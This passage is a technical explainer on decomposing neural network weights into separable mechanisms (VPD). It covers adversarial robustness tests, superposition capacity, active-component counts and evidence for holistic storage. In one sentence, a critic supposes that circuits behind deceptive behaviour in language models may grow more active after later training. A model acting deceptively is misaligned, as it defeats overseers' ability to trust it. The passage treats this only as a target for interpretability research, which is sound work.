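A circuit is a set of weights that carries out one computation. VPD divides weights according to when the network needs them, so it has trouble separating circuits if the network always uses them together or uses all of them on every token.

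Suppose two circuits lie in the same matrix, one as the rank-one part U₁V₁ᵀ and the other as U₂V₂ᵀ. The same matrix is also the sum of two blends:

½(U₁ + U₂)(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ + ½(U₁ − U₂)(V₁ − V₂)ᵀ

If we multiply this out, the mixed terms cancel and leave the two original parts. An input that needs both circuits also needs both blends. If every input needs both circuits, all five losses are the same for the two decompositions, so optimising them doesn't favour the real one.

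Suppose the network uses each circuit on a fraction f of tokens, independently of the other. An average of 2f real parts are then active per token. Both blends are needed whenever either circuit is in use, so an average of 2(2f − f²) blends are active per token.

| Share of tokens that use each circuit | Active count, real parts | Active count, blends | Saving from the real parts |
|---|---|---|---|
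| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

A perfect optimiser would still find the real parts at 99 per cent, but an ordinary one could easily miss such a small advantage.

When the developers announced VPD online in 2026, a critic asked whether it depended on each part mattering for only a few tokens. The critic guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. For example, circuits behind deceptive behaviour might be fairly rare while a model learns from ordinary text, but much more active after later training.

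One developer replied that VPD can find a circuit that is almost always on, such as the pair of subcomponents that directs attention to the previous token. The developer agreed that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token of every text. If the circuits were sometimes unused, separating them should lower the loss, unless they were always unused at the same time. The developer did not know whether VPD could do this in practice for very common circuits.

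So the critic's worry applies to groups of always-on circuits, not to single ones. A circuit that every input needs is not, strictly, a separable mechanism for those inputs, because a researcher could not remove it harmlessly on any of them. But two such circuits can still do different things. One might track how formal a text is, and the other which language it is in. Removing the first would spoil the choice between "children" and "kids", while removing the second would produce words from the wrong language. Each would contribute separately to a task, which the holistic thesis denies. VPD's losses don't reflect this difference, because they measure how much the output changes, not how it changes. A researcher could look for unusual texts that need only one of the circuits, or compare which predictions change after each removal.

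### Many mechanisms in one rank-one matrix

Unrelated mechanisms can also add up to a single rank-one matrix, as in Alex Gibson's "ping pong" construction, described in *Block structured computation in superposition* (2025). Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a version with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where only one circuit is active at a time.

Eight neurons in each layer hold the value the network is processing, and the rest hold a code for the circuit in use. Each circuit has a different pair of origin and target neurons, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. The value starts on the origin neuron. In the next layer, the code adds a large negative number to every value neuron except the target, so the other seven output zero. The value therefore passes through a single weight, from origin to target, and another weight returns it in the layer after that.

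The weights between the two sets of eight neurons form an 8-by-8 matrix, and each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit. While one circuit is in use, a researcher can remove the other 63 entries in any combination without changing the output. The matrix therefore contains 64 separable mechanisms.

However, the eight entries in a column also form a rank-one matrix. The eight columns add up to the whole matrix, and only one of them is necessary for any given input. The importance loss is the same for 8 columns as for 64 separate entries, and both decompositions hold up against any adversary. The eight rows would meet these criteria equally well, so two perfect searches could return different parts.

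The frequency loss breaks the tie in favor of the separate entries. Suppose each of the 64 circuits occurs 512 times in a batch of 32,768 positions. The frequency loss is then about 12 for the columns and 9 for the separate entries. With the weight of 0.0001 from the 2026 run, separating the circuits lowers the total loss by 0.0003. For comparison, one subcomponent active at every position adds 0.0002 to the weighted importance loss.

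This problem may also occur in language models. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the subcomponent's input direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

The formula for the frequency loss came mostly from trial and error, but there is also a theoretical argument for it. A small error in a subcomponent does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents have to be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs half the error, which takes one more binary digit per number. The description length therefore grows with the logarithm of how often the model uses the subcomponent.

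The frequency loss can also split a single mechanism in two. Suppose a mechanism reads direction v, and its inputs are v + a in code and v + b in prose, where v, a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. Then v is the sum of (v + a − b)/2 and (v − a + b)/2. The first responds only to the code and the second only to the prose, so splitting the mechanism lowers the frequency loss. But if the input were v alone, each half would respond at half strength, which suggests that they belong together.

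With either error, a few parts would still reproduce the output on every input, so the network would not look holistic on the tests of reconstruction and of how many parts are active. But the errors would distort the apparent number of mechanisms, and someone who found one part active in unrelated contexts might wrongly conclude that the network cannot distinguish those contexts.

### Ten thousand pairs in a thousand dimensions

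Interference can make a correct decomposition fail outright. For example, we can enlarge the two-pair memory to n = 10,000 pairs in d = 1,000 dimensions, with random keys and outputs of length one. The weight matrix is the sum of 10,000 rank-one parts, so we know the correct decomposition.

When the memory receives one of its keys, the matching part returns the right output at strength 1. The idle parts also add a little of their own outputs, because the other keys are not exactly at right angles to the input. We can check whether this matters by measuring the total of these additions along a competing direction, such as the output of a different pair.

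An idle part contributes the overlap between its key and the input, multiplied by the overlap between its output and the rival direction. The squares of a unit vector's overlaps with d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical overlap is 1/√d, or about 0.03. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for interference between random directions. The product of two such overlaps is typically about 1/d, or 0.001, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

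Because the contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n such terms grows with √n, so the total is about √n/d = 100/1,000 = 0.1. The strongest of the 10,000 competing outputs usually reaches only about 0.4, so the memory can reliably pick the right one.

An adversary can prevent the cancellation by keeping every idle part that contributes a positive amount and removing the rest. To find the new total, we need the average size of a contribution, ignoring its sign. Overlaps in many dimensions closely follow a normal distribution, for which the average size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The average size of one overlap is therefore √(2/π)/√d, and that of a product of two independent overlaps is 2/(πd). About half of the n parts contribute a positive amount, so the total is

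n/2 × 2/(πd) = n/(πd) = 10,000/3,142 ≈ 3.2

The rival answer now outscores the correct one 3.2 to 1, although the adversary removed only idle parts. The memory therefore fails the test even though it was built to be separable.

Ordinary interference grows with the square root of the number of stored pairs, n, while worst-case interference grows with n itself. A memory with d = 1,000 dimensions can therefore work normally with tens of thousands of pairs, even though an adversary can overwhelm it once it holds more than about 3,100, where n/(πd) reaches 1.

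This is why Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch. Suppose the adversary tries to push the answers to m different keys towards the same rival. The average of m random keys has length about 1/√m, so the average push falls to n/(πd√m). For 100 keys, that is 0.32 instead of 3.2. The adversary could still spoil one answer by concentrating on it, but not all 100. But sharing masks does little to protect a decomposition with a systematic flaw, since the same removals do damage on many inputs. Sharing should also help less in a language model than this calculation suggests, because activations on different texts resemble one another more than random keys do.

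Rank-one subcomponents also make the test stricter. If two subcomponents of one mechanism cancel each other out, an adversary can remove one and leave the other, even when removing the whole mechanism would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that grouping subcomponents only after training makes the test stricter than necessary, and they don't know how much this matters in practice.

### How many circuits fit in a given width

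Interference is a better excuse for a failed decomposition if many circuits share the same weights. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, estimated how many could fit. They embedded T small circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network with D neurons per layer, of which only z circuits are active at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the maximum is

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

The number of circuits grows with the square of the width, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. But the number of features (properties of the input) that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if the layer computes nothing from them. Computation is more demanding because the weights of idle circuits remain in place and pass on errors from earlier layers.

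This construction also bears on the assumption that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. In a 2025 online discussion of SPD, a critic argued that components in superposition should add up to more than the weights, because several computations use the same weights. Bushnaq and colleagues answered that the circuits in their framework add up to exactly the network's weights, and that there can't be more circuits than weights. They had not managed to devise a general framework in which the circuits don't add up to the weights. This gives the assumption some support, but trained networks may use designs that nobody has thought of.

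*Rotations in Superposition* tested the theory with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each circuit was four neurons wide and repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector if a switch was on. For layers of 1,000 neurons, the formula gives a limit of about 62,500 circuits when one is active at a time. The researchers used 557, but the errors still grew quickly. With one circuit active, all 557 beat a trivial guess for the first two rotations, but with three active, at least one failed to beat it on the first rotation. Once the errors were large enough to activate neurons that should have been inactive, those neurons produced more errors.

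Training can apparently produce a similar design, since the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained also gives each input its own small set of hidden units. A description that uses these sets and only three adjustable numbers comes within about 10 per cent of the trained network's loss. But the network has only one hidden layer, and in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction the largest errors don't appear until the second.

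Real language models may be far below the theoretical limit. Lucius Bushnaq reports in *Rotations in Superposition* that early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 small rarely found more rank-one pieces than a layer has neurons. If a memory holds no more pairs than it has dimensions, n/(πd) is at most 0.32, and the adversary can't overturn a typical answer.

The 2026 decomposition has only about 415 live subcomponents per matrix, so with 768 dimensions the formula gives a worst case of about 0.17. This is a rough estimate, because real subcomponents differ in strength, their directions are not random, and errors can grow from layer to layer. VPD may also have undercounted mechanisms by merging some of them. Still, interference explains that decomposition's collapse under strong attack less convincingly than the memory with 10,000 pairs might suggest.

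### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest basing it on the removals researchers might realistically make and the inputs they care about. For example, to erase a model's knowledge of biology, someone would remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology, and the model should then behave as before on other subjects. The set of removed subcomponents is very unlikely to match the exact pattern of interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would probably go wrong only on that text.

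They accept that idle circuits still contribute slightly to the output. They think a description that omits these circuits is mostly faithful, and that being much shorter usually makes up for what it misses.

Even in mathematical models, the results depend on the standard of error. Li and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for a network to report, for every pair of stored features, whether both are present. When very few features are active, driving the expected number of wrong answers toward zero takes twice the width needed to drive the probability of any wrong answer toward zero. The first standard is stricter because a rare bad case can produce many errors at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that guarantees covering every possible combination of active features may reveal little about average accuracy.

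The choice of separability test depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to delete a single fact can tolerate weaknesses that would worry someone who has to guarantee that no combination of edits will break the model. But once a researcher has chosen the inputs, the permitted removals and the acceptable error, whether a decomposition passes is a fact about the network. Two researchers with different purposes could agree on how much damage every removal does and disagree only about how much is acceptable.

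A less subjective standard would be whether a contribution helps the network do what it was trained to do, but this is hard to apply to individual weights. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced how a small language model completes the word "acetylcholine", and found it unclear which weights improve predictions in some context and which produce noise that the model tolerates. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this kind of noise a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

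The standard is easier to apply to all the idle parts together. In the memory with 10,000 pairs, removing every idle part makes the answer more accurate because it removes only interference. The 2026 language model's predictions got worse without its supposedly unneeded subcomponents, so by the same standard some of them were probably useful. However, a trained model might also have adapted to its own interference, in which case removing that interference could make its predictions worse.

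A flexible standard also lets both sides protect their positions. Someone who believes in separable mechanisms could excuse any failure by saying nobody would make those removals in practice. A defender of the holistic thesis could insist on robustness to every removal, but would then have to call the 10,000-pair memory holistic, even though we built it by adding separate parts.

Ramsey and colleagues asked whether a network could lose one item and keep the others, so the test should select items for removal by their content, not by how their interference adds up. In the 10,000-pair memory, removing one pair lowers the score of its own answer from about 1 to about 0.1 or less, while a typical score for any other key changes by about 0.001. For a trained network, researchers could decide in advance how much change to accept in other items, then remove components one at a time, in random groups,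 and in groups that deal with the same subject.

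## What the number of active components shows

The number of components active on each input doesn't show whether those components have separate jobs, and it depends heavily on how researchers count them. So even if hundreds of components help to choose a single word, the network may not be working as an integrated system.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues counted the subcomponents behind individual predictions of their four-layer language model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". On average, 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents are active at each token, but many of them serve other predictions. To isolate the ones behind "her", the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for this prompt alone. They kept the importance penalty, but the only output they considered was the probability of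 "her" in that position.

This search had two versions. In the first, the model only had to predict "her" with all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents switched off, and six subcomponents were enough. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. In the second, the prediction also had to hold under random and adversarial masks, and the search kept 150 subcomponents.

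| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest off | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

A third search, with random masks but no adversary, kept 14 subcomponents, and an adversary again pushed the probability below 0.0005. The results were similar for "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents were enough when the rest were turned off, but the search with an adversary kept 158.

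The adversary may not explain the whole difference between 6 and 150, because the importance penalty was also about eleven times heavier in the search that kept six. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as heavy, but the counts still differed by a factor of eleven.

The small sets are sufficient, meaning that they give the right answer when everything else is absent, but this tests only one combination. Suppose the six subcomponents add 5 to the score for "her", a second group adds 6 to the score for "the", and a third group subtracts 4 from the score for "the". With all three groups present, "her" wins by 5 to 2. With only the six, it wins by 5 to 0, which is why a small set can give the answer a higher probability than the full model does. But if we remove only the third group, "the" wins by 6 to 5. The third group therefore matters to the answer even though the six are sufficient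 without it. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar explanation for the princess prompt, where the six subcomponents don't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

Sufficiency also differs from necessity, which is how much the model loses when a set is removed. Two nearly sufficient sets can differ enormously in how necessary they are. Mayner measured both properties on the same language model in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, after grouping the model's subcomponents into clusters by several methods. On a prompt that called for a closing parenthesis, the clusters chosen by one method restored 99 per cent of the log-probability that the model lost when everything was switched off, and those chosen by another restored 92 per cent. Removing the first set from the full model divided the probability of the parenthesis by about 85 million,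 while removing the second divided it by about 300.

The figure of 150 is also uncertain. An adversary that took only four steps still lowered the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, so some relevant subcomponents are probably missing. But the search may have kept other subcomponents only to guard against unlikely combinations of interference, because with a single prompt the adversary can't be made to use the same masks on many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the adversary control only subcomponents that were initially active on the prompt.

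Even the larger set, with 150, includes only about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 30,000 possible uses of the model's live subcomponents. These figures count a subcomponent separately at each of the three tokens up to "lost".

### Many active parts with separate jobs

A network can also use all its parts on every input even if each part has its own function. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The transformer gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

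The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn. The network computes the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a + b, and then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

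Every input uses all five frequencies, and each has an identifiable place in the weights. The matrix that converts the hidden units into answers consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 respond mainly to one frequency. The error rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed all the other frequencies together.

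The frequencies also contribute in different ways, so removing each one makes different mistakes more likely. In the equal-weight version, removing frequency 52 lowers the right answer's score to 4, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16, with scores of about 3.2. When frequency 14 is removed instead, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 22, with scores of about 2.5.

If a decomposition found the ten directions, all ten would be active on every input. By this measure the network looks as integrated as possible, even though we can say what each part does. Like other circuits that are always on, the frequencies might be hard for VPD to separate, and they are not separable mechanisms in the strict sense, but they still make separate causal contributions. Because the network performs only one simple task, we can't infer from it how often high counts in language models have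 this explanation.

Neuron counts are even less informative, because the training method can change them without changing the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31. Ordinary training corrects some neurons much more than others. In a modified version, they rescaled the corrections in the first hidden layer to the same size for every neuron. Both versions learned the same kind of frequency-based algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8 and 97.6 per cent at the smaller of the widths below.

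The effective number of neurons was estimated from the sizes of their outgoing weights. It equals the layer's width if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights.

| Neurons in the layer | Effective number, ordinary training | Effective number, equal corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 154 | 254 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

In the wider layer, the modified training spreads the same kind of computation over six times as many neurons. The estimate also depends on the measure. When Sager and colleagues accounted for how active each neuron was, the effective number for ordinary training in the smaller layer fell to about 87.

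### Few active parts that depend on each other

A low number of active components doesn't show that they work independently. In an attention layer, the current token produces a query and each earlier token produces a key. The model multiplies the query by each key to get an attention score, which determines how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one. Each pair of query and key subcomponents therefore contributes a product to the score. If the query subcomponent has strength 3 and the key subcomponent has strength 2, the pair adds 6. Removing either subcomponent loses all 6, and so does removing both.

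The language model's subcomponent for attending to recent tokens belongs to the query matrix. It works with a subcomponent of the key matrix that is active on 99.8 per cent of tokens. Only these two subcomponents are involved, but neither can do the job without the other.

When parts feed the same hidden units, the effect of one can also depend on what another adds, because a unit's response is not proportional to its input. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated this dependence for pairs of subcomponents in the MLP layers. A pair scored highly if both subcomponents had large weights to the same units and were often strongly active together. In the first layer, most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from related subcomponents or from a few that interacted with almost everything.

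The second layer has the lowest active count of the four, but its components had particularly many strong interactions, so a low count seems to be a poor guide to whether components are independent. However, the researchers suspect that something went wrong with the decomposition of that layer, and their measure doesn't show how much the interactions affect the model's output.

There is some reason to expect interactions between unrelated computations to be weak. If the weights for locating the Eiffel Tower changed the result of a calculation about months, the model would make mistakes, and training would tend to reduce the interference. This reasoning does not apply to parts that work on the same problem, so they may interact strongly.

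### Comparisons that make a count informative

The number of active subcomponents is more informative as a share of the live ones. The first layer of the language model has more than twice as many active subcomponents per token as the second, but they make up a smaller share of its live subcomponents (1.2 per cent against 2.2 per cent). A share near 100 per cent would rule out the idea that different inputs use different subcomponents, but modular addition shows that the subcomponents could still do separate jobs.

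It also matters whether similar inputs use the same subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search with an adversary on "The prince lost his crown", it kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 kept for the princess prompt, 95 appeared again at the same position, but those that carry the information about being female did not. If the model used the same 150 subcomponents for every input, the count would be the same but the case for integration would be much stronger.

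The choice of threshold can change the apparent structure as well as the number of active components. Mayner tested this on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping subcomponents by whether they were active on the same inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the mechanisms and 0 is chance, the groups scored 0.98 when "active" meant an importance above 0.1, but 0.76 when it meant above 0.01. Many of the smallest importance values apparently had little to do with the mechanisms.

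VPD's training pushes toward a count of active components that barely changes over a wide range of thresholds, even if the network's real contributions are more gradual. Late in training, the importance loss is close to a count of the subcomponents in use, so it is lower for a few high importance values than for many middling ones. A stable count therefore does not by itself show that the network divides sharply into needed and unneeded parts.

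A better test is to vary the required accuracy and see how many parts are needed at each level. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the importance network to do this, so that one decomposition could give both short, approximate descriptions and longer, more accurate ones. Sager and colleagues provide a simple example. Their networks can use up to 15 frequencies, and the researchers kept only the strongest.

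| Frequencies kept | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, equal corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

The network with ordinary training uses six or ten frequencies, depending on how many mistakes we accept. The curve is more useful than either number, and it shows that the other network uses more frequencies at every level of accuracy.

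Researchers could also compare models of different sizes. If larger models mostly add mechanisms for special situations, the number of live components should grow much faster than the number active on each input. For example, live components might rise from 10,000 to 40,000 while active components rise from 200 to 250. If active components rose from 200 to 800 instead, each input would still activate 2% of the live components. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need full decompositions of several models, trained on the same text and reconstructed equally well. They should count components rather than neurons, because the effective number of neurons can depend on the training method. In the experiment by Sager and colleagues, making the layer eight times wider roughly doubled that number under one method and multiplied it by eight under the other.

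A model with separate mechanisms should also need fewer of them to continue a simple repeated phrase than to finish a sentence that requires grammar, facts and context. A count that stayed high even on the easiest inputs would be better evidence of integration than a high average. The existing searches don't show whether the count falls on easier inputs, partly because their settings differ. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.119 after "< u" and 0.547 after "< u , v", yet the searches kept similar numbers of subcomponents (162 and 158). The first search had twice the importance penalty, so it might have kept more under equal settings.

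### Predicting joint removals from single ones

The most direct way to test whether active parts contribute separately is to remove them one at a time, use the results to predict the effect of removing several together, and then check that prediction. If the effects of two parts are additive, removing both lowers the right answer's score by the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

| How A and B work | Score without A | Score without B | Additive prediction without both | Actual score without both |
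|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 3 and B adds 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Either can supply the same 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| They supply 4 only together | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| A adds 4 and B subtracts 4 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The prediction fails in the second row because each part is a backup for the other, and in the third because each part depends on the other. In the last row, the effects are additive even though the parts cancel out, and VPD's strict rule would count both as active. All four cases would have an active count of two or less, so we can tell them apart only by removing parts.

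The bracket prompt is a real example. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two subcomponents that most directly favour the closing bracket, both separately and together. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without the first, to 0.243 without the second, and to 0.046 without both. The separate drops add up to 0.389 + 0.304 = 0.693, which is more than the original 0.547, so by this calculation the effects are not additive.

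Probabilities can't fall below zero, so they are a poor scale for adding effects. Odds (the probability of the bracket divided by the probability of anything else) work better, because adding to a score multiplies the odds. The odds start at about 1.21. Removing the first subcomponent divides them by 6.4, and removing the second divides them by 3.8. If the effects were independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, giving a probability of 0.048. The actual probability is 0.046, so the two subcomponents contribute almost independently to this answer, although Bushnaq and colleagues found that one also feeds into the pathway that leads to the other.

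A similar problem affects accuracy. When Sager and colleagues removed the two strongest frequencies from the network with ordinary training, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Removing the next two lowered it by another 39 points, although they were weaker. This is probably because the network outputs the answer with the highest score, so the first removals mostly shrink the correct answer's lead and later ones let another answer overtake it. Additive contributions can therefore look dependent on each other when measured by accuracy.

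The attention layers are harder to interpret. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last token lowers the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015, and removing the third layer's lowers it to 0.02. If the two layers contributed independently, removing both would lower it to about 0.0003. But the third layer partly relies on information from the second to find the opening bracket. If both belonged to a single chain, removing one would already break it, and removing both should leave the probability close to 0.015. Removing both would show which description is more accurate.

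A network can still be made of parts with definite jobs when researchers fail to predict the effect of removing several parts together. Some parts may back each other up or work in a chain, and a researcher who knows this can correct the prediction. The case that the network is holistic would be stronger if correcting for interactions between pairs also failed because each part's effect depended on many others at once.

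This is difficult to test on a large scale because 205 active subcomponents form 20,910 pairs and far too many larger groups to try. Mayner planned to compare interactions between clusters in the language model, but the test required 256 matched pairs for each comparison and one of the methods produced none. Researchers could instead measure the effects of removing each subcomponent alone and a sample of the pairs, use those measurements to predict the effect of removing random groups of 5, 10, 20 and 50, and see how quickly the predictions get worse as the groups grow.

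## What a network without separable mechanisms would look like

If a decomposition fails and a researcher rules out a poor search, too little compute and the wrong criterion, holistic storage is the only known explanation left. This is weak support, because there may be another explanation nobody has thought of. The case would be much stronger if holistic storage had consequences of its own that researchers could look for.

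### Ten answers in one seed

We can build a holistic memory from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number (its seed) into a long string of ones and zeros that looks random. To store the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, we write them as ten ones and zeros and try seeds until the generator's first ten digits match. Each seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so this takes about a thousand tries. We can then throw away the list, because the seed is enough to recover every answer.

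No part of the seed holds any particular answer. If we change one of its digits, the generator produces an unrelated string, and each answer has an even chance of being wrong. We could look for a second seed that changes only the tenth answer, but it would probably look nothing like the first. Ramsey and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the widespread differences between Networks A and B.

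Holistic storage is therefore possible, but a network is unlikely to learn it in this form. Gradient descent makes small changes that each improve the answers a little, but a seed one digit away from the right one is no better than any other. Finding a seed that gives 100 right answers by trial and error would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A trained network might be holistic in some less extreme way, but the example is a reason to start with a fairly low probability that it is.

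### What holistic storage predicts

If no part of the weights contributes separately to any task, removing any part should damage all the network's abilities. Some abilities may suffer more than others, such as long calculations, which have many steps that can go wrong. The test is whether different removals damage different abilities. This table uses invented figures to show the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

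| Network | Part removed | Fall in arithmetic | Fall in spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 40 | 10 |
| First | Q | 20 | 5 |
| Second | P | 40 | 10 |
| Second | Q | 5 | 20 |

In the first network, arithmetic suffers four times as much as spelling whichever part we remove, so it may just be more fragile. Fragility can't explain the second network, where each part matters more to a different ability. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain damage. Damage that affects both abilities equally is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that we have divided the weights in the wrong places. For example, removing any single weight from the two-pair memory spoils both answers, although the memory has two separable mechanisms.

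Describing how a holistic network handles any one input should also take nearly as many numbers as the network has weights. The total length of a decomposition is a poor test of this. If VPD's 9,972 live subcomponents are of average size, they contain about 31 million numbers, slightly more than the 28 million weights they came from, but only about 205 of them are needed at each token. Those 205 contain roughly 0.6 million numbers, about 2 per cent of the number of weights, though they reproduce the output imperfectly. In a holistic network of the same size, every input would require close to all 28 million, just as each of the ten answers requires the whole seed.

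Repeated decompositions of a holistic network should reach equal losses but find unrelated parts, since no division would be better than any other. VPD's subcomponents agree across runs much less than one would like, but far more than chance. Transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the model's final output agreed about as poorly. Their average similarities were 0.44 and 0.35, compared with about 0.5 for VPD's input and output directions, so some of the disagreement may come from training on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that networks learn well partly because many different solutions work. If so, a separable network could also have many good decompositions.

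Comparing related searches provides a better test. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer language model for the numpy prompt alone, for the pandas prompt alone, and for both together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 69 closely matched one from a single-prompt run: 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 apparently served both prompts. We would not expect this much overlap if the divisions were arbitrary.

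Finally, a better search method should not help decompose a holistic network. So far, though, the method has turned out to be the cause of several faults. SPD, for example, split subcomponents spuriously when the importance penalty was too large. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they stopped masks from becoming slightly negative.

### Uneven damage in trained models

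In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a different way of dividing the weights to test how damage spreads. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction. They averaged it over many texts, which separates widely shared directions from specialised ones. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised text and 0 on the rest, the averages are 1 and 0.1, so the specialised direction looks flatter.

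They then edited a language model with 7 billion parameters. In parts of three layers, they kept the directions that accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and removed the flatter ones.

| Kind of task | Share of original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
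| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one example, the edited model repeated its original, correct reasoning about three flocks of sheep word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

This damage is very uneven, but the fragility of recitation could explain some of the unevenness. A passage from the training data counted as recited only if it matched for dozens of tokens in a row. If each of 48 tokens had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the edit, the whole passage would survive only about 9 per cent of the time. Length is a weaker explanation for the historical quotations, which had to match for only eight tokens but still fell to 16 per cent. A single edit also can't show a double dissociation, which requires a second edit that damages reasoning more than recitation.

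The same method gave stronger evidence in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained it with random labels on 10 per cent of its images, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. The edit cut the share of these images given the memorised wrong label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Fragility can't explain these improvements. The remaining weights must already have been able to recognise most of these objects, but the memorised labels had been overriding them. However, the experiment separates two broad groups of directions, not individual mechanisms.

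Vigouroux and Sharkey came closer to individual mechanisms when they erased "np" and "pd" separately from their 12-layer model, a double dissociation between two very similar items. They also found subcomponents in the four-layer model with narrow roles in CSS, such as one active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing CSS-specific subcomponents made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

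### Networks trained to keep mechanisms apart

Researchers can also force a network to share fewer weights and see what it learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of dense models that predicted code equally well.

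One task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, needed only nine connections. One hidden unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the models still performed well when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the part relevant to each task at its average activation. Performance fell severely when they removed only that part.

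So a network can predict code with largely separate mechanisms, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks do. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, which suggests that sharing weights is very useful. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. This is evidence that the dense model has a corresponding signal, though the evidence concerns activations rather than weights. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

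Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied a stricter test to single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. They then repeated the test on new text. The table covers only nonzero weights.

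| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
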